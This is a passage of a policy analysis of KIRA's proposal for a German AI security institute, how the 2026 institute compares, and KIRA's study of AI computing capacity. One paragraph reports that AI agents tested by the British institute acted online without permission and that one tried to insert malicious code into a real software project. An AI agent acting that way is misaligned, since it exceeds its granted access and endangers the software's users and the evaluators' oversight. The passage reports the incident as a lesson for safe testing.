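On 17 March 2025, three weeks after a federal election, Fox and Leicht turned this complaint into a plan for a German AI security institute. KIRA sent the plan to the Foreign Office, the Chancellery and the ministries for digital affairs and the economy. The outgoing government still ran these offices, but Fox and Leicht addressed their demands to the next government.

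Their model was the British AI Security Institute, which the UK founded in 2023 and which tests leading AI models before their release. It had more than 100 employees by then. The German institute would have at most three tasks:

- spotting new trends in AI early and working out what they mean for policy;
- advising the federal government on AI and national security;
- technical research on AI-enabled threats to national security.

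Fox and Leicht expected a narrow task to keep the institute able to act. It would not study AI's effects on society in general or write new rules alongside the AI Act. On safety standards, they wanted it to do only technical research so that it would not duplicate the work of regulators and standards bodies.

Fox and Leicht doubted that Germany could rely on its partners' institutes, because the US and Britain might not always share security findings in time, especially when their own interests were at stake. A foreign institute would also want a counterpart in the German government who could assess what it shared. The EU's AI Office could not replace a German institute either, because it has no mandate for national security and is itself a regulator.

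Fox and Leicht argued against giving the institute regulatory powers because it would need companies' trust. Companies choose whether to show a state institute an unreleased model, and they will probably show more to an adviser than to an authority that can penalise them. For the same reason, Fox and Leicht wanted a clear division of labour between the institute and the Federal Network Agency (*Bundesnetzagentur*), which was due to supervise the German market under the AI Act.

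### Why KIRA wanted a state-owned company

Fox and Leicht preferred a limited company owned by the federal government, like SPRIND, the federal agency that funds high-risk innovation. They argued that such a company could react quickly and recruit internationally on competitive terms. They advised against an ordinary public authority or a university institute.

German rules prevent federally funded bodies, even companies, from paying their staff more than comparable federal employees. SPRIND can exceed this limit only because a special law allows it to do so for compelling reasons (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*, 2026). The same law lets SPRIND manage 30 percent of its yearly federal funding itself and carry that money over into later years. In its Lobbyregister entry on the proposal, *AI Security Institute* (2025), KIRA asks for an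 exemption from the pay limit as well as for the company form. As a company without the exemption, the institute could hire faster but would still have trouble competing with AI companies for staff.

In its register entry, KIRA also asks that the institute eventually have access to classified information. KIRA gives no reason there, but the institute would need this access to advise on national security. Without intelligence reports, it would miss part of the threat, and partner services would have little reason to share secrets with it.

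A company form would do less to protect the political independence that Fox and Leicht also wanted. As sole owner, the government would appoint the managing director and could issue instructions. The founding law or the articles of association would have to protect the institute's independence, and KIRA's proposal does not specify how either should do so.

Fox and Leicht used Britain's expected spending of about 60 million euros a year as their benchmark for the budget. Pralle and colleagues put the British institute's funding at 66 million pounds, or roughly 75 million euros. They found that most German proposals ranged from 60 million to at least 75 million euros, which places KIRA's figure at the lower end.

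### The institute Germany created

On 8 June 2026, fifteen months after KIRA's paper, the National Security Council, chaired by the Chancellor, decided to set up a German AI Safety and Security Institute. According to dpa's *Germany to set up national AI safety institute* (2026), digital minister Karsten Wildberger wanted the institute to follow the British example and quickly test new models such as Claude Mythos. Anthropic, which developed Mythos, had delayed its release after warning that the model could find security holes in operating systems, and the German government at first had no access to it.

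dpa-AFX's *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start* (2026) reported on 31 August that the institute had started work in Berlin without a ceremony. For now, it is a "virtual" body with no legal form of its own and draws on two existing authorities, the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) and the Federal Network Agency. The table compares it with KIRA's plan.

| | KIRA's proposal | German institute, autumn 2026 |
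|---|---|---|
| Scope | Threats to national security | Risks and opportunities of advanced models, with a wider remit planned |
| Power to regulate | None | None |
| Federal Network Agency | Clearly separate | One of the two founding authorities |
| Legal form | Federally owned company | Undecided |
| Pay | Exempt from federal limits | Undecided |
| International network | Germany as a member in its own right | Membership intended |

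The institute matches KIRA's proposal most clearly in its lack of regulatory power. The BSI has confirmed that the institute will not regulate companies or supervise the market. The government also wants it to provide technical expertise and help assess strategic risks, which covers much of what KIRA proposed.

The role of the Federal Network Agency is the clearest departure, and it bears on KIRA's reason for separation. Pralle and colleagues point out that if a company voluntarily lets the institute test an unreleased model and the testers find a serious weakness, the agency might use this information to ask the European Commission to act against the company under the AI Act. A company that foresees this may share less. They suggest that the institute should pass only general findings to the two authorities and keep information about individual developers to itself. This would remove much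 of the danger, but it is harder to organise while the authorities' own staff run the institute.

This arrangement did save the government time. The institute officially began work twelve weeks after the decision, and its core was reportedly active by early August. A new company with SPRIND's freedoms would first have needed a law. France, which Fox and Leicht cited as an example for Germany to follow, also built its institute from existing organisations instead of creating a separate legal entity. The arrangement is therefore defensible as a temporary solution, but it would be a poor permanent one if developers did become reluctant to cooperate.

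The institute's scope is also wider than KIRA proposed, and its limits are still unclear. The council's decision seems to have been mainly about cybersecurity. The founding authorities divide the work so that the BSI handles security, such as protection against cyberattacks, and the Federal Network Agency handles safety, which means keeping the models themselves from becoming dangerous. The government wants to add staff and subjects in a second phase. The institute is also supposed to pass security findings on to companies and civil society, whereas KIRA had described an adviser to the government.

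*What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026) describes two camps on the institute's scope. The digital industry association Bitkom wants the institute to study only threats from the most advanced models. Researchers at the AI research centre DFKI want it to also cover privacy, ethics and the use of AI in areas such as employment, healthcare and policing. KIRA's plan falls in the first camp. A narrow remit makes sense for a new institute that has to compete for a small number of specialists, and it makes the institute's role clear to developers. But it leaves the other harms to labour and data protection authorities, which also need people who understand AI.

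Wählisch also points out that an institute without regulatory powers can discover a dangerous ability in a model but cannot make the company fix it or delay its release. The government has not yet laid down who must respond to such a finding, or when the institute must inform the BSI, the Federal Network Agency or the EU's AI Office. Fox and Leicht's KIRA paper does not specify a procedure either. The strict separation from regulators that it proposes would make one more necessary, because the institute would have to pass its warning to another organisation before anyone could act.

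The lack of powers does not guarantee access to models either. Pralle and colleagues note that even the British institute has reportedly had difficulty getting some models before release. The testing also carries risks. In July 2026, AI agents that the British institute was evaluating acted on the live internet without permission, and one tried to slip malicious code into a real software project. The institute had given the agents internet access and had not actively monitored them. It disclosed the incident itself and began to change its testing practices. A German institute doing the technical research KIRA proposed would need firm limits on what its test systems can reach.

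The permanent site is also undecided, as Berlin is the location only for the first phase. Saarland had formally campaigned for Saarbrücken and Bavaria for Munich, and individual members of the Bundestag had suggested Dresden and Darmstadt. Fox and Leicht named no city, but an institute that advises ministries, perhaps on classified matters, has good reason to stay near them.

### Other supporters and KIRA's part

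KIRA was one of several groups that wanted an institute. Germany had endorsed the idea in May 2024, when it signed a statement with nine other countries and the EU at the AI summit in Seoul. By March 2025, Germany and Italy were the only signatories outside the international network of such institutes. Fox and Leicht's article cites an earlier open letter in which leading German AI researchers called for an institute. Another group of researchers proposed a broader design in October 2025.

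The German AI Association registered its demand for an institute in the Lobbyregister's *Schaffung eines AI Safety Institut* (2026) on 29 June 2026, three weeks after the government's decision. Bitkom welcomed the decision and asked for a research mandate separate from those of existing bodies. The TÜV-Verband, which represents Germany's technical inspection companies, wanted close ties between research and practice.

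KIRA updated its own Lobbyregister entry on 30 June, a day after the AI Association. In it, KIRA still says it is campaigning for the government to create an institute and does not mention that the council had just decided to do so. The entry is therefore not a reaction to the decision, though the points it lists on legal form and pay were still undecided.

KIRA's influence on the outcome is hard to establish. Its paper reached the Chancellery more than a year before the decision, and several of its ideas reappear in the later debate. But dpa's report and Wählisch's analysis do not mention KIRA, and neither does the main text by Pralle and colleagues, which discusses the company model in detail. The alarm over Mythos explains the timing better. According to Wählisch, the institute gained wider attention in Germany during a debate about whether attackers could use Mythos against the financial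 system. KIRA probably helped make the idea familiar in Berlin, but there is no evidence that it designed the institute or has a role in it.

### The study on computing capacity

KIRA's second large proposal of 2025 concerned the data centres that train and run AI models. On 16 September, Privitera gave a keynote titled *Towards a Better Environment for Frontier AI in Europe* at Bitkom's AI & Data Summit in Berlin. The programme does not summarise the talk. On 21 September, KIRA sent a study on a related subject to the federal digital ministry, which was consulting the public on a national data centre strategy.

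Fox, Privitera and Schnitzer (2025), in *KI-Rechenzentren in Deutschland*, estimated how much computing capacity Germany would need by the end of 2028. KIRA's co-author Monika Schnitzer, an economist at LMU Munich, chairs the German Council of Economic Experts, which advises the federal government. KIRA sent the study to parliamentary groups, members of the Bundestag, the Chancellery and five ministries, but declared the project only the following February, in the Lobbyregister's *KI-Rechenzentren* (2026). The 31-page document filed there, Fox, Schnitzer and Privitera (2025), is a revised edition from October with the same three estimates and six groups of recommendations.

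The study measures capacity in "H100 equivalents", the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would deliver the same computing power. Germany had less than 2 percent of the world's AI computing capacity. Its largest AI supercomputer, Jupiter in Jülich, had about 24,000 H100 equivalents, compared with about 275,000 in xAI's Colossus in Memphis. Even if every known German project went ahead, the country would reach at most about 225,000 to 250,000 within three years.

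Fox and colleagues describe three strategies and leave the choice to the government.

| | Low ambition | Medium ambition | High ambition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Use foreign models in key sectors | Use foreign models throughout the economy and public administration | Also train Germany's own leading models |
| H100 equivalents | 850,000 | 3.4 million | 6 million |
| Power needed | 0.8 GW | 3.4 GW | 5.9 GW |
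| Share of world capacity | 0.4% | 1.5% | 2.7% |
| Public funding (EUR) | Low tens of billions | Mid tens of billions | Low hundreds of billions |

If AI changes the world about as much as the internet did, they expect the first two strategies to let Germany share in the gains at a reasonable cost. If it changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, but faster, they think only the third would keep Germany competitive and independent. The third strategy would be very expensive insurance against a change that might not occur, so the argument for it depends on how likely one considers that change.

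### How the estimates work

The low and medium estimates begin with 1.6 gigawatts of German data centre capacity in 2025. Fox and colleagues let this grow by 27 percent a year, a rate from a forecast that the consultancy McKinsey made for the British government. After four years, from the start of 2025 to the end of 2028, the total is:

1.6 × 1.27⁴ ≈ 4.2 gigawatts

The paper then converts the 4.2 gigawatts of power into a number of chips. Nvidia's B200 chip uses 1,000 watts. Other hardware in the data centre multiplies this by 2.03, and cooling and other losses add 10 percent, which makes about 2,233 watts per chip. So 4.2 gigawatts can run about 1.9 million B200 chips. Each does the work of 2.27 H100s, which gives 4.3 million H100 equivalents. The low strategy covers 20 percent of this demand with data centres in Germany, and the medium strategy covers 80 percent.

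The estimate's weak point is its starting figure of 1.6 gigawatts, which covers all data centres whose construction makes them suitable for AI, whether or not they run it. At the study's own conversion rates, this capacity would hold about 1.6 million H100 equivalents, roughly seven times what Germany would have after completing all its known projects. A Bitkom study reported in heise online's *AI boom* put the capacity of German AI data centres at only 530 megawatts. With that starting point and the same growth rate, demand at the end of 2028 would be about 1.4 gigawatts, a third of KIRA's estimate of 4.2 gigawatts. Existing capacity can understate demand, because German companies also rent computing power abroad. Even so, KIRA's estimate is better read as what Germany might need if AI spread through most of its suitable data centres than as a forecast.

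The high estimate uses a different method. Fox and colleagues assume that the computation used to train a leading model grows by a factor of 3.5 to 4 a year and reaches 1.5 to 2.3 × 10²⁸ operations by the end of 2028. An H100 can perform 989 trillion operations a second at the relevant precision, and training achieves about 40 percent of that rate. To finish in 258 days, a developer would need 1.7 to 2.6 million H100s. Running the finished models for users would take another 0.8 to 6.9 million. The total is therefore 2.5 to 9.5 million, and the table gives the midpoint, 6 million.

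The lower end of this range falls below the medium strategy's 3.4 million chips, although the high strategy is supposed to include everything in the medium one. Adding only the training chips to those 3.4 million gives 5.1 to 6 million, so the midpoint of the range is reasonable on the study's assumptions. The growth rate matters more, and Fox and colleagues concede that it could be much lower. Germany could then train a competitive model with far fewer chips.

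### Responsibility, permits and security

Whatever the strategy, the study recommends at least 200,000 H100 equivalents by 2028 in "sovereign" data centres, which must be in Germany or elsewhere in the EU and have a German or other European operator. The chips can come from anywhere, because Europe cannot produce competitive ones in the next few years. Germany would control the chips it had installed but would still depend on the US for new ones. The study recommends that the Chancellery secure that supply.

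It also calls for one central body, such as an AI infrastructure board in the Chancellery, to coordinate the ministries for digital affairs, energy, the economy, the interior and research. Bitkom and the German AI Association had already suggested such a board. Fox and colleagues point to the liquefied gas terminals that Germany built quickly during the 2022 energy crisis with coordination from the Chancellery.

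They propose "special compute zones" with faster permits, for instance on disused industrial sites that still have a strong grid connection. A single authority would decide on each application. If it raised no reasoned objection within a fixed period of perhaps three to six months, the project would count as approved. German permits often take two years or more, and a grid connection can take up to seven years. Operators who agree to use less electricity at peak times could be connected sooner. Faster permits are useful under all three strategies, so this proposal does not depend on the uncertain demand estimates. With automatic approval, however, an overworked authority could let a project through without examining its effects on neighbours or the environment.

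The section on security is closest to KIRA's earlier work. Someone who steals a model's parameters can use its abilities without the developer's safeguards, for example for military purposes. The study recommends the two highest security levels defined by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, for data centres that run leading models or serve critical infrastructure. These levels are meant to withstand attacks by states, which are stronger opponents than the group of about ten professionals described in the Code of Practice. No data centre in the world met them at the time, so the study recommends government funding for research and pilot projects. Security also matters commercially, according to the study, because other countries might forbid their companies to run leading models in German data centres that are easy to break into.

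In March 2026, the government sent the Bundestag its finished data centre strategy, the *Rechenzentrumsstrategie* (2026), which aims to at least double Germany's total data centre capacity by 2030. Capacity for AI and high-performance computing should quadruple, according to Metalnomist's *Germany Data Centre Capacity Strategy Targets Major AI and Grid Expansion* (2026). From Bitkom's baseline of 530 megawatts, that would mean about 2.1 gigawatts, which is more than KIRA's low strategy but well short of its medium one, and two years after KIRA's target date. Bitkom forecast almost exactly this growth, so the target alone is not evidence that KIRA persuaded the government to aim higher.
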